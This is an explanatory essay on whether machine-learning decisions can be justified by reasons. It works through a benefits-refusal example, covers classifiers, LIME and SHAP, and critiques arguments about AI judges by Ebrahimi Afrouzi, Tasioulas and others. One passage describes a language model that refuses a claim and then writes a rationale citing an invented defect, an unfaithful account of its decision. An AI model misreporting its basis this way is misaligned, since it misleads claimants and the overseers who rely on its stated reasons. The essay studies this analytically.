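# Can machine-learning decisions be justified by reasons?

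## Reasons, causes and the rationales that models give

Officials and courts usually owe people reasons for their decisions. A benefits office writes to tell claimants why it rejected their claims, and a judge explains a ruling in a written opinion. Machine learning, which builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules, now produces some decisions of this kind. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, mentions ranking job applicants and estimating whether an accused person would offend on bail. Newer systems called language models can also write a paragraph of reasons with the decision, often as fluently as an official. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a paragraph can justify the decision.

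Part of the disagreement concerns what reasons are for. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes for giving reasons in law: better and fairer decisions, a chance to contest the decision, respect for the people on both sides, and authority for the decider. The first depends on an effect that comes before the decision, since an official who knows she will have to write reasons tends to take more care and to lean towards decisions she can defend. The same paper separates explaining a decision, which means picking out the factors that led to it, from justifying it, which means showing that it was right. AI researchers have not settled on definitions of either word, as *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes, so two plainer terms are useful. A *rationale* is the text or speech someone offers as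 the reasons for a decision. The *basis* of a decision is whatever the decider actually relied on in making it.

### One claimant, three refusals

Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, has a savings limit. The official guidance *Treatment of capital* sets it at £16,000, and a claimant with more than that is not entitled. (The government's public page, *Universal Credit*, has the word "usually", since different rules cover some people who moved over from tax credits. The example ignores them.)

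Suppose a clerk, a classifier and a language model each refuse a claimant who has £18,000. The clerk reads her file, applies the limit and sends her a letter about it. The classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, computes a score that depends mostly on her postcode, and the score is high enough for a refusal. The language model receives the text of the rule and her file, outputs "Refused", and then outputs a paragraph citing the limit and her £18,000. All three reach the outcome the rule requires.

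### Kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out the standard vocabulary. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone acts on it. With the limit in force, the claimant's £18,000 is a normative reason to refuse her, and it would be one even if nobody had opened her file. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone actually made the decision. For the clerk, the £18,000 is both. The two can also differ, as in the encyclopedia's example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but her motivating reason is that her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit.

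Some reasons explain an action without favouring it or motivating anyone. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, although it never happened. The fact that he believes in it explains the killing, and nothing favours killing her. Similarly, if a clerk refuses more claims when he is tired, his tiredness might explain a refusal, but he does not consider it when deciding, and it is no ground for refusing anybody.

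The postcode explains the classifier's refusal. But whether a classifier can have a motivating reason is disputed, so "basis" is the safer word for machines.

A second distinction comes from the theory of knowledge. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, discuss a man named Alfred who has good evidence for a proposition and believes it, but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. Other philosophers had used Alfred to argue that good evidence is not enough to justify a belief. Feldman and Conee reply that two assessments are in play. Alfred's belief is justified, because his evidence supports it. It is not *well-founded*, because he does not hold it on the basis of that evidence. (Their full definition also requires that no larger body of evidence in his possession should fail to support the belief.)

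Both assessments carry over to decisions. A decision is *supported* if there are good normative reasons for it, and *well-founded* if the decider also based it on those reasons. The clerk's refusal is well-founded, while the classifier's is only supported, like Alfred's belief. Nobody can yet tell which kind the language model's refusal is, because its paragraph would look the same either way. Alfred's case does not settle which assessment matters for a benefits office or a court. Feldman and Conee call his belief justified but defective, so defenders of machine decisions can cite the first judgment and critics the second.

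Even the clerk's case becomes harder if he applies the limit correctly but only because his manager rewards refusals. The encyclopedia gives a similar example, in which someone runs into a burning house to save a child but does it for the praise. The rescuer acts on the right reason in one sense but not in another. Philosophers disagree about what is missing. Some think it is the right kind of concern, and others think it is a kind of knowledge. If a decision needs this missing element to be well founded, many human decisions are not well founded either.

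### How a classifier comes to weigh a postcode

Developers don't have to enter the £16,000 limit to train a classifier. They collect past claims and label each with its outcome. The program starts with arbitrary weights, one for each input. It computes a score for every past claim, measures how far the scores are from the recorded outcomes (the "loss"), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes the standard check, in which developers also measure the error on claims they kept out of training.

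The simplest classifier is a weighted sum with a cut-off. The program here rejects any claim that scores above 2 (the numbers are invented).

| Input | Weight | Contribution with £18,000 | Contribution with £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, in thousands of pounds | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Lives in a certain postcode district (yes = 1) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Years at current address (4) | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
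| **Score** | | **2.96** | **2.80** |

Savings count towards the score, but they cannot change this claimant's result. If she had no savings, she would score 2.60 and the program would still refuse her. If she had £18,000 and an address outside the district, she would score −0.04 and the program would pay her, in breach of the rule. It would also pay people who had spent four years at such an address and had savings of up to £120,000.

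Training could produce weights like these if, for example, the savings figures in the old records were often missing or out of date, and most claimants in one district happened to be over the limit. The postcode would then predict refusals better than the recorded savings did. With clean records, the same procedure would probably have put most of the weight on savings, and the classifier would have tracked the limit closely, though whether it would be following the rule or only complying with it is a separate question. So this classifier's bad basis does not follow from the method alone.

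Real classifiers do rely on stand-ins of this sort. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined one that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The test score did not reveal this. Larger classifiers, such as neural networks, stack many layers of weighted sums, so they cannot be read from a short table.

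### How a language model produces a verdict and a paragraph

A language model is a neural network that works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Later rounds of training reward outputs that people or automatic checks rate well.

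In the savings example, the model produces the token "Refused" before the paragraph, so the paragraph cannot have helped to produce it. The network then computes the paragraph from a text that already contains "Refused", and a defence of refusal is the likely continuation. But the savings limit and the £18,000 were both in the input, so the consideration given in the paragraph may well have affected the verdict even though the paragraph itself did not.

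If the claimant's savings were £10,000 and nothing else changed, the clerk would no longer refuse the claim. Under the real rules, the claimant would receive the benefit with a deduction of £4.35 for each £250 above £6,000, a total of £69.60 a month. The classifier would still refuse, with a score of 2.80. The language model's first answer doesn't show what it would do. Two models might produce the same paragraph, word for word, when the savings are £18,000. At £10,000, one would switch to an award, while the other would output "Refused" again and follow it with a paragraph about some other supposed defect in the claim.

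A reason is *causally efficacious* if the decision could have changed had the reason been absent or different. A rationale is *faithful* if it reports the factors that actually drove the decision. Of the two models, only the first gave a faithful paragraph. Researchers test real systems for faithfulness by changing the input or the stated reasons and observing whether the verdict changes.

### Explanation tools that work from outside

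When nobody can read the weights, developers often turn to tools that probe a model by its inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's paper introduced one of the best known, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME takes the case in question and makes many altered copies of it, for instance by deleting words from a message. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and limits how many inputs the sum may use. If *f* is the model and *g* the simple substitute, LIME looks for the *g* that makes this total small:

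$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is a simplified version of it that people can read (such as a list of which words are present), and π is a number that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original case *x*. The weights in *g* are the explanation. For the claimant's refusal, the method should give the postcode far more weight than anything else.

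The result holds only near the case in question. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an input can matter a lot there and little elsewhere, or the reverse. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no simple sum that fits it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that choosing the copies at random adds further uncertainty.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, divides a score among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings. The method starts from an average case, replaces the average values with the claimant's real ones one at a time, and records how much each replacement moves the score. An input's share is its average effect over every possible order of replacement. If the average claimant has £5,000 in savings and six years at the same address, and one in ten claimants lives in the district, the average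 score is −0.20. This claimant's score of 2.96 is 3.16 higher, of which the postcode accounts for 2.70, savings for 0.26 and her shorter time at the address for 0.20.

Neither tool justifies a decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that such contributions do not by themselves make a legal or ethical case for the outcome. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gives the fuller argument. A model may be inscrutable, meaning that people cannot make sense of its rules even when they can inspect them. It may also be nonintuitive, meaning that people can understand the rules but not see why they should hold. Tools like LIME help with inscrutability. Once a tool reveals the role of the postcode, most people can immediately see that it is a poor ground for refusing a benefit, but they rely on their own intuition to judge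 this. Intuition fails when a model has found a real pattern that nobody would have thought of, and those are the patterns that make machine learning worth using.

### Three meanings of "post hoc"

Critics often dismiss machine rationales as "post hoc", and the phrase covers at least three different complaints.

"Post hoc" can mean *later in time*. The clerk's letter is post hoc in this sense because he decided first and wrote afterwards. There is nothing wrong with that, since the letter reports the grounds on which he decided. When a language model outputs its reasoning before its verdict, as many now do, its rationale is not post hoc in this sense.

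It can mean that the rationale was *causally idle*, so that it did nothing to bring about the decision. This does not depend on the order of the text. A model might print a page of reasoning and then a refusal that it would have printed whatever the page contained. This is the usual meaning in the psychology of human judgment, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a family of theories on which the reasons people voice are mostly idle. The same paper adds that a good justification invented after the fact can spread and then shape how people act in later cases. For example, a clerk who makes up a ground for one refusal may apply it to another case the following week.

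"Post-hoc" can also mean *reconstructed by someone else*, which is how machine-learning researchers tend to use the term. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) calls an explanation "post-hoc" when it comes from treating the model as a black box, as LIME does. Such a reconstruction may be accurate without justifying the decision. A LIME report may correctly show that the classifier refused someone because of their postcode, but a postcode is not a good reason to refuse anyone. A lawyer who defends the same refusal by citing the £16,000 limit gives a good reason, but not the one the classifier used.

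The strongest complaint is that a rationale came after the decision and had no influence on it. Strictly speaking, a *post hoc rationale* is one produced after the decision is fixed, so the rationale itself played no part in the decision. The consideration it cites may still have played a part, as the clerk's letter shows.

### The question

If good normative reasons support a decision and a rationale states them correctly, does justifying the decision also require it to be based on those reasons? If so, can a machine-learning system meet this requirement, and do human decision-makers meet it?

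Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that legal decisions must have a normative basis and that AI systems cannot supply one, because they decide on the basis of correlations, whatever text they produce. Paar (2026) likewise argues that judges must provide reasoned justification and that AI cannot, and regards this as a difference in kind. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Ebrahimi Afrouzi quotes at length, requires an AI judge to give persuasive reasons for its decision, but not to explain how it reached that decision. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) states a similar principle for artificial agents generally, that an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it. Defenders of the *parity argument* hold that whatever disqualifies machine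 reasons disqualifies human ones too. Cox (2026) concludes that the demand for explanation gives human judges no advantage, and a more radical version of the argument adds that reasons can no more be found in neurons than in a network's weights.

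## The argument that machine decisions have no normative basis

Most objections to automated judging concern mistakes. The system might be biased, or overlook a fact, or misread a statute. Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets mistakes aside. He supposes that an AI system can produce, word for word, the ruling a good human judge would have written, and he argues that the ruling would still be defective as a legal decision. His argument runs roughly as follows:

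1. In any desirable legal system, a judge must reach the right outcome and must also reach it on the right sort of basis.
2. A basis is of the right sort only if it is "responsive to normative inquiry". It must at least be the kind of thing that could justify the outcome, even if it fails to.
3. AI systems reach their outputs on the basis of statistical correlations, and perhaps some causal inferences.
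4. Correlations and causes are not the kind of thing that could justify a legal outcome.
5. So an AI system's ruling lacks the right sort of basis, however accurate it is, and no desirable legal system should treat it as valid.

He calls what premise 2 requires a "rationale", but he means the basis of the decision. His thought experiments support premises 2 and 4. Premise 3 depends on a general account of how AI works and is the premise most open to evidence.

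### The Martian judge and the syntax monster

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several "stances" for predicting how a thing will behave. An astrologer uses a person's date of birth, while a physicist uses the laws of nature and what the thing is made of. Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict, days in advance, the ink marks that would spell out the closing Dow Jones average. They would do this by tracking particles rather than by thinking about brokers and bids, as people do.

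Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes one of these Martians a judge. In a universe that physics fully determines, the Martian works out what marks the court's printer would have produced if a human judge had heard the case, and issues them as the ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi then adds a creature of his own, the syntax monster, which lives in a universe where the patterns in existing texts determine the patterns in future ones. The monster takes the parties' briefs and a vast body of earlier writing, perhaps giving extra weight to a particular author's habits, and calculates the text that the human judge would have written. He stipulates that both creatures always get every word right.

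Suppose the ruling is that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian could truthfully answer that certain particles were arranged in a certain way at a certain time, so that a human court would have printed an order to pay. The monster could truthfully answer that certain strings of characters occur with certain frequencies in certain texts. Either answer might fully explain how the ruling came about, but neither refers to anything Tom did, promised or owed, so neither explains why he *should* pay.

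A human judge could give the same kind of answer, so the problem does not come from the creatures being alien. Some research, which other scholars dispute, links harsh decisions to judges who have not eaten. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably walk away with a chuckle if a judge's whole answer to him were that she had missed lunch.

The problem does not arise in every job, either. If the monster replaced an economist who writes daily market forecasts, nothing would be missing, because the economist's report also rests on causes and correlations. A newspaper editor could likewise print the monster's prediction of what Anna, the paper's critic, would have written about a new novel. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the basis of the review doesn't matter, but the basis of a court ruling does, because a ruling tells someone what they must do.

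The monster's answer may still be relevant as evidence that a reason exists, but it is not itself that reason. A lawyer who tells Tom that any competent judge would order him to pay also gives him good evidence that he owes the money. But if Tom asks what those judges would rely on, the lawyer can tell him about the loan or the contract, whereas the monster can offer only its prediction.

As Ebrahimi Afrouzi acknowledges, we know how the two creatures in the thought experiment decide only because he has stipulated it. The case therefore shows that a judge who relied only on correlations would lack a normative basis, but it cannot show that any real machine is such a judge.

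### A very low bar

Premise 2 requires only that the basis of a ruling include some normative material, such as a rule, a precedent or a legal value. The judge may apply the rule mechanically, and the rule may even be pointless or corrupt, since a bad rule is still the kind of thing people offer as a justification. The basis may also include other influences, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that human judges rely partly on causes and correlations. In a footnote, he says that even a tyrant's whim would meet this requirement.

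This is much weaker than requiring a well-founded decision, which must rest on *good* reasons. The clerk who applies the £16,000 savings limit easily meets the weaker requirement, and so would a clerk who applied a cruel and foolish rule, but the classifier that refuses people because of their postcode does not.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi deliberately sets a low standard. Critics of AI often hold machines to standards that human institutions do not meet, and he wants one that any real court could satisfy. But the low standard also makes his argument harder to prove. If any normative element in the basis of a decision is enough, he has to show that AI decisions contain none, and a single rule that helps determine the decision at any stage would be a counterexample.

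### What the argument does not assume

Ebrahimi Afrouzi tries to avoid several philosophical disputes that other critics of AI judges enter. One is whether a law can be valid without being morally justifiable, as legal positivists hold and anti-positivists deny. The legal scholar Joshua Davis has argued that the case against AI judges depends on who is right. If interpreting the law partly means deciding what it morally ought to be, machines are unfit for the work, but if it only means describing what the law is, they may do as well as people. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that his requirement is itself a legal one, which positivists can accept too. Most legal systems happen to impose it, appeal courts regularly send cases back because the reasoning was wrong, and there are good grounds for keeping it.

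Nor does he assume that machines lack understanding or consciousness. He is willing to grant that the monster understands every sentence it writes. He also does not rely on the complaint that AI is a "black box". The postcode classifier illustrates why. Anyone can read its three weights, and a claimant who read them would still have no answer to the question of why she should be refused. Finally, he denies that he needs dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above the physical brain. (His reply to the point that neurons are not normative either concerns levels of description, and is a separate matter.)

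These concessions make premise 3 harder to defend. If a machine can fully understand the savings limit, it is not obvious why it could never rely on that limit. Ebrahimi Afrouzi grants that the machine understands the limit but denies that this understanding has any role in the decision, and that denial needs support. In another footnote, he says he does not object to functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. He claims instead that a human judge and an AI judge function differently. That is a claim about how particular systems work, so its support would have to come from facts about those systems, and such facts can also count against it.

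He also has to explain why his argument does not count against traffic lights and breathalysers, which have no normative basis for anything. He answers that these devices make no demands. The law demands that drivers stop when the light is red, and the light's colour is merely a condition in that demand, whereas an AI judge would issue the demand itself.

This distinction may be hard to maintain. A parliament could enact that anyone whom a certain program finds liable must pay, and the program's output would then be part of what the law requires, just as the red light is. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that such a statute hands the judging itself to the program, whereas a breathalyser only measures alcohol and a rule that people wrote in advance determines what follows from the reading. That seems fair, but then the exemption should also cover any AI system that reports a fact to which a written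 rule applies. He seems to want the exemption to be narrow. He says his argument applies to existing practices such as automated payment orders, where a judge copies the result from software, and that lawyers have every reason to object to them.

### Tasioulas, Purves and colleagues, and Paar

Tasioulas reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to the rule of law. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight principles that a legal system should satisfy, and the last, "congruence", requires officials to act in line with the law as announced. Tasioulas argues that an output that happens to match the law does not fully satisfy this principle, since the people subject to a decision should have some assurance that the judge reached it *because* it accords with the law.

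Tasioulas raises four worries about systems built on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A decision may have no explanation, or it may have one that ordinary people cannot follow. It may also have an explanation that people can follow but that does not justify it. His example of this third worry is Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Finally, the system may produce a proper legal justification that had no causal role in the decision, a justification he calls a kind of "fool's gold".

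The third worry is close to Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument. Tasioulas allows that older AI, whose rules programmers wrote by hand, might avoid all four worries, but it would still fail a further test he calls answerability. A human judge can commit herself to upholding the law and to a particular ruling, and can take responsibility for both. The designers of a system can answer for building and deploying it, but Tasioulas thinks this responsibility is more diffuse than a judge's responsibility for one decision about one person. He therefore asks for more than Ebrahimi Afrouzi does, since basing a decision partly on a rule would not be enough.

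His conclusion is milder, though. He treats these as real losses to weigh against the gains in consistency, speed and cost in each proposal. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says no desirable legal system should accept AI rulings as valid, but he also writes that the hard question is how much people will value having normative reasons behind judicial decisions.

An earlier version of the argument concerned weapons that choose their own targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to these weapons. The first is that moral judgment cannot be reduced to a set of rules for a computer to execute. The second is that, even if the first is wrong and a weapon could make the morally correct choice every time, it could not do so for the right reasons. On the accounts of reasons they discuss, taking something as a reason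 involves an attitude, such as believing that it counts in favour of an action or having it strike one as important while deliberating. They hold that AI has no such attitudes. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who cannot appreciate moral reasons. Armies will inevitably recruit a few such people by accident, but adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight would be a different matter.

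Purves and colleagues therefore depend on a claim about machine minds that Ebrahimi Afrouzi avoids. They also require the *right* reasons, while he would accept any normative material. They say explicitly that other considerations can outweigh their objection. For example, a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, while an ordinary landmine makes no choice. The smarter mine might still be better overall.

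The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to draw the same distinctions as human soldiers, such as combatant from noncombatant, and to respond appropriately when people blame them for errors. A robot that did both would at least be sensitive to considerations for and against firing. Purves and colleagues could reply that being sensitive to a consideration is not the same as taking it as a reason.

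Paar sets the most demanding standard: a judge needs social skills to establish the facts, legal skills to interpret and apply the law, and the ability to justify the result. Paar argues that AI falls short on all three. Paar's most distinctive point is that when the law leaves a question open, the judge assigned to the case has to settle it from her own reflection and sense of justice. A model that learns from past rulings cannot do this, and it filters out the differences between judges' discretionary choices as noise. Paar also holds that justifying a ruling is part of making it, so a system that cannot make a legal decision cannot give reasons for one, whatever text it produces.

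Parts of this case concern what AI systems cannot yet do, so technical progress could weaken it but not Ebrahimi Afrouzi's case. Paar also traces the incompatibility to the current conception of a judge, which societies can revise. Ebrahimi Afrouzi agrees that a legal system without his requirement is possible, but argues that nobody should want one.

### Do AI systems only predict what people would decide?

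In support of premise 3, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI "decides" cases only in a metaphorical sense. The system outputs the result that it predicts people will regard as correct. For example, a program that moderates social media predicts whether a human moderator would flag a post, rather than judging whether the post is hateful. All such systems rely on the assumption that future events, including human judgments, depend at least partly on patterns in past events. More data and computing power can make the predictions more accurate, but in his view they cannot change the kind of reasoning involved.

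His main example is an experiment by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, which tested whether a model could learn to enforce a rule from labels that only describe the facts. They invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure in the dress code and high sugar content in the meal policy.

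For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the descriptive condition, 20 people looked at each item and, without seeing the rule, said whether each feature was present. The researchers then applied the rule, counting an item as a violation for any participant who had ticked at least one feature. In the normative condition, 20 other people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked out the features that justified their answer.

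The two procedures gave different results, though logically they should agree. People who judged the rule directly were more lenient under all four codes. The average gap in the share of people finding a violation was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The proportion of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Among meals on which the descriptive labellers disagreed, the proportion was about 63%.

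Balagopalan and colleagues tested some obvious explanations for the difference. Telling the descriptive group the purpose of the labels (for example, that the clothes were for an office or school) did not remove it. It also didn't matter whether people gave their verdict before or after identifying the features. The researchers suggest, as one interpretation, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, but feel no such pressure when they are only describing a picture.

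The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the direct human verdicts as the correct answers. Models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The average loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels, or from throwing away between 50 and 95% of the data. (For comments, results varied a lot between training runs, and some of the accuracy differences were not statistically significant.)

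These models fit Ebrahimi Afrouzi's description well. Each learned to reproduce a human answer, and the better ones learned from answers to the right question. But the experiment used classifiers that learn from human labels, so it was bound to produce such models and is not evidence that every AI system works that way.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi also misdescribes the weaker models. He says they first predict whether people would see the prohibited feature and then apply the rule with "if-then" logic, but Balagopalan and colleagues applied the rule to the labels *before* training. The trained models predicted a verdict directly from a picture, with predictions about the three features as separate outputs, so they did not apply a written rule to new cases.

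### A hybrid that applies a written rule

The system that Ebrahimi Afrouzi described is easy enough to build. Suppose a benefits office trains a model to estimate claimants' savings from their bank statements, and a line of ordinary code refuses any claim where the estimate is above £16,000. The model uses correlations to work out that one claimant has £18,000, and the code refuses her claim. But if she asks why she was refused, the true answer is that she has £18,000 and a rule excludes anyone with more than £16,000. If the office raised the limit in the code to £20,000, the system would pay her.

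Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that mechanically applying a rule is enough to meet his standard. The hybrid system does this, so it appears to meet the standard. If it does, then the basis of some AI decisions contains a normative element.

He could reply that the hybrid is outside his subject, because he limits the argument to technology that generates its outputs from data through correlations, and the line of code does not do that. This reply is consistent, but it would greatly narrow his claim that no past, present or future AI system escapes the critique, since the expert systems of the 1980s consisted largely of hand-written rules. If every system containing a written rule falls outside the argument, the argument rules out only one way of building an AI judge.

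He could also say that the code does not really apply a rule, because a processor compares two numbers and the legislators who set the limit make the demand. But the hybrid would then closely resemble a breathalyser, which he permits. The system either has a normative basis of its own or supplies a fact to a law that has one, and his objection fails in both cases.

A better reply is that the written rule may contribute little. The savings limit is unusually precise, but suppose the rule is instead that a dismissal must not be unfair, or that a comment must be respectful. Almost all the difficulty then lies in deciding whether the dismissal was unfair, and the hybrid would leave that to the statistical model. The rule would only convert "unfair" into "unlawful". Balagopalan and colleagues' findings support him. Even with features as plain as whether a dog is large, people did not seem to establish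 the facts first and then apply the rule. The researchers conclude that normative judgment is a holistic process that does not divide neatly into those two steps.

This reply has force, but it is hard to reconcile with the low bar. Ebrahimi Afrouzi asks only for *some* normative material, and the hybrid has some even when the rule is vague. To exclude the hybrid, he would have to require that norms also guide the harder part of the decision. That is reasonable to want from a judge, but it is stricter than the standard he defends, and he could no longer say that any human legal system would easily meet it. Under his current standard, the hybrid seems to be a real exception to premise 3, at least for clear-cut rules like the savings limit.

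### Models trained on checked outcomes

Reinforcement learning provides a different kind of counterexample, with no written rule at the moment of decision. It trains a system by reward, as in the later rounds of a language model's training. The reward can come from people's opinions or from a check on the result. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules and the result of each game but no records of human play. Developers train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming, where software can test whether an answer is correct.

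AlphaZero wins with moves that experts find baffling, so it would be odd to say that it predicts which moves people would regard as right. A language model could be trained in the same way to decide benefits claims. It would give a verdict on each of thousands of files with verified savings, and a short program would reward it whenever the verdict was correct under the £16,000 limit. No human decision about any claim would enter the training, so if past officials had often misapplied the limit, nothing in the training would lead the model to repeat their mistakes.

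So the claim that AI only ever predicts human judgments is too strong. Ebrahimi Afrouzi partly allows for this in a footnote, which makes an exception for systems that predict facts independent of anyone's judgment, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. He could drop this claim and keep the rest of the argument. Premise 3 depends on the system's reliance on correlations, and he could say that the rewarded model has merely learned which outputs go with a reward, instead of which go with human approval. The claimant who asks why she should be refused is no better off if the answer is that refusals of files like hers were rewarded in training.

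But that answer describes how the model was formed, which may not be what it relies on now. A trainee clerk might learn the savings limit entirely from a supervisor's corrections, but his later refusals need not rest on a wish to avoid being corrected. To show that the trained model's basis contains no rule, Ebrahimi Afrouzi would need evidence about what happens inside the model when it decides, which the training method does not supply. If he counts anything learned from feedback as "correlative", premise 3 becomes true of far more than machines.

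His stronger reply is that little of law resembles chess. A program can check whether savings exceed £16,000, but not whether a driver took reasonable care or a sentence was proportionate, so the reward for such questions would have to come from people who rate the answers. The model would then be learning what those people approve of, which is very close to his original description. He also points out that many cases have no right outcome fixed in advance to check against, and that a result is right partly because a defensible process produced it.

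This limits the counterexample to the parts of law where the answers are definite. Even there, Ebrahimi Afrouzi could say that the rule exists only in the program that assigned the rewards. Training has made the model reliably decide as the rule requires, but he would deny that it does so because the rule requires it.

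## Complying with a rule and following it

Immanuel Kant drew this distinction in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child who would not notice an overcharge. The shopkeeper does what honesty requires, but he does it because a good reputation brings in customers. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty.

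A decision-maker *complies* with a rule by deciding as the rule requires, for whatever cause, and *follows* it by deciding that way because the rule requires it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses "comply" differently. He says that people "conform" to a reason when they do what it favours and "comply" with it when they act for that reason, so his "comply" is close to "follow" as used here.

Kant's standard is so high that a clerk who applies the £16,000 savings limit only to keep his job fails it, as the shopkeeper does. Yet the clerk does look up the limit and apply it, which the postcode classifier never does. A broader point of Kant's suits machines better. He says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. A falling stone complies with the law of gravity without any idea of it, while the clerk has an idea of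 the savings limit and uses it, whatever his motive.

### Training, habit and the internal point of view

In sections 185 to 202 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued against the idea that people follow a rule when they have it in mind and consult it. In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to write out a series by adding 2 each time, and tests him on numbers up to 1,000. Beyond 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. The teacher could explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil might misunderstand the explanation too.

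*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises the problem: if following a rule were only a matter of interpreting it, any course of action could agree with the rule under some interpretation. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation and that shows in what people do, and he connects it with training, custom and agreement. He also distinguishes obeying a rule from thinking you are obeying it.

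The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars faced a similar regress. If children had to understand the rules of a language before they could learn it, they would need another language to understand them in. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, explain his solution, which places "pattern-governed" behaviour between behaviour that merely happens to fit a pattern and behaviour that intentionally obeys a rule. Adults who already know the rules reward some of a child's responses and discourage others, until the child moves reliably from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet". The child's behaviour fits the rule because of this training, even though the child does not have the rule in mind.

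The benefits model that a program rewards for correct verdicts seems to belong in this middle category. If the limit had been £20,000, its designers would have trained a different model, so the rule helps explain the model's refusals through its training, even if the model does not use the rule when it decides. The two-way contrast between complying and following leaves out this possibility.

H.L.A. Hart brought the distinction into the philosophy of law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he notes that everyone in a group might drink tea at breakfast without any rule requiring it. A rule exists only if people also treat the behaviour as a standard, criticise those who depart from it and regard the criticism as justified. Hart calls this attitude the *internal point of view*. Drivers treat a red light as a reason to stop, whereas an outside observer sees it only as a sign that they probably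 will. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's syntax monster is in the observer's position, because it predicts what a court would print without treating the law as a reason for the decision.

Hart's standard is lower than Kant's, because people can accept a rule out of self-interest, or just because others do. Ordinary citizens may obey the law without accepting it, but Hart requires officials to accept it, which is why his theory matters for machine judges. *H.L.A. Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials* argues that computers could not be officials, because they cannot take the internal point of view. Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, sees serious problems in Hart's idea that a social rule consists of a shared practice plus an attitude, and proposes a theory based on acceptance instead.

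### The robot chief justice

*Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* (Kerr and Mathen, 2014) applies Hart and Wittgenstein to an imaginary case. Surgeons in London operate on the injured Chief Justice of the United States and discover that he is a machine. A robotics company had built him as an experiment and then left him alone. He had no built-in politics, only the ability to learn. He graduated from Harvard Law School and wrote landmark opinions. In a later post under the same title, Kerr (2019) adds that the company programmed the robot to believe it was human.

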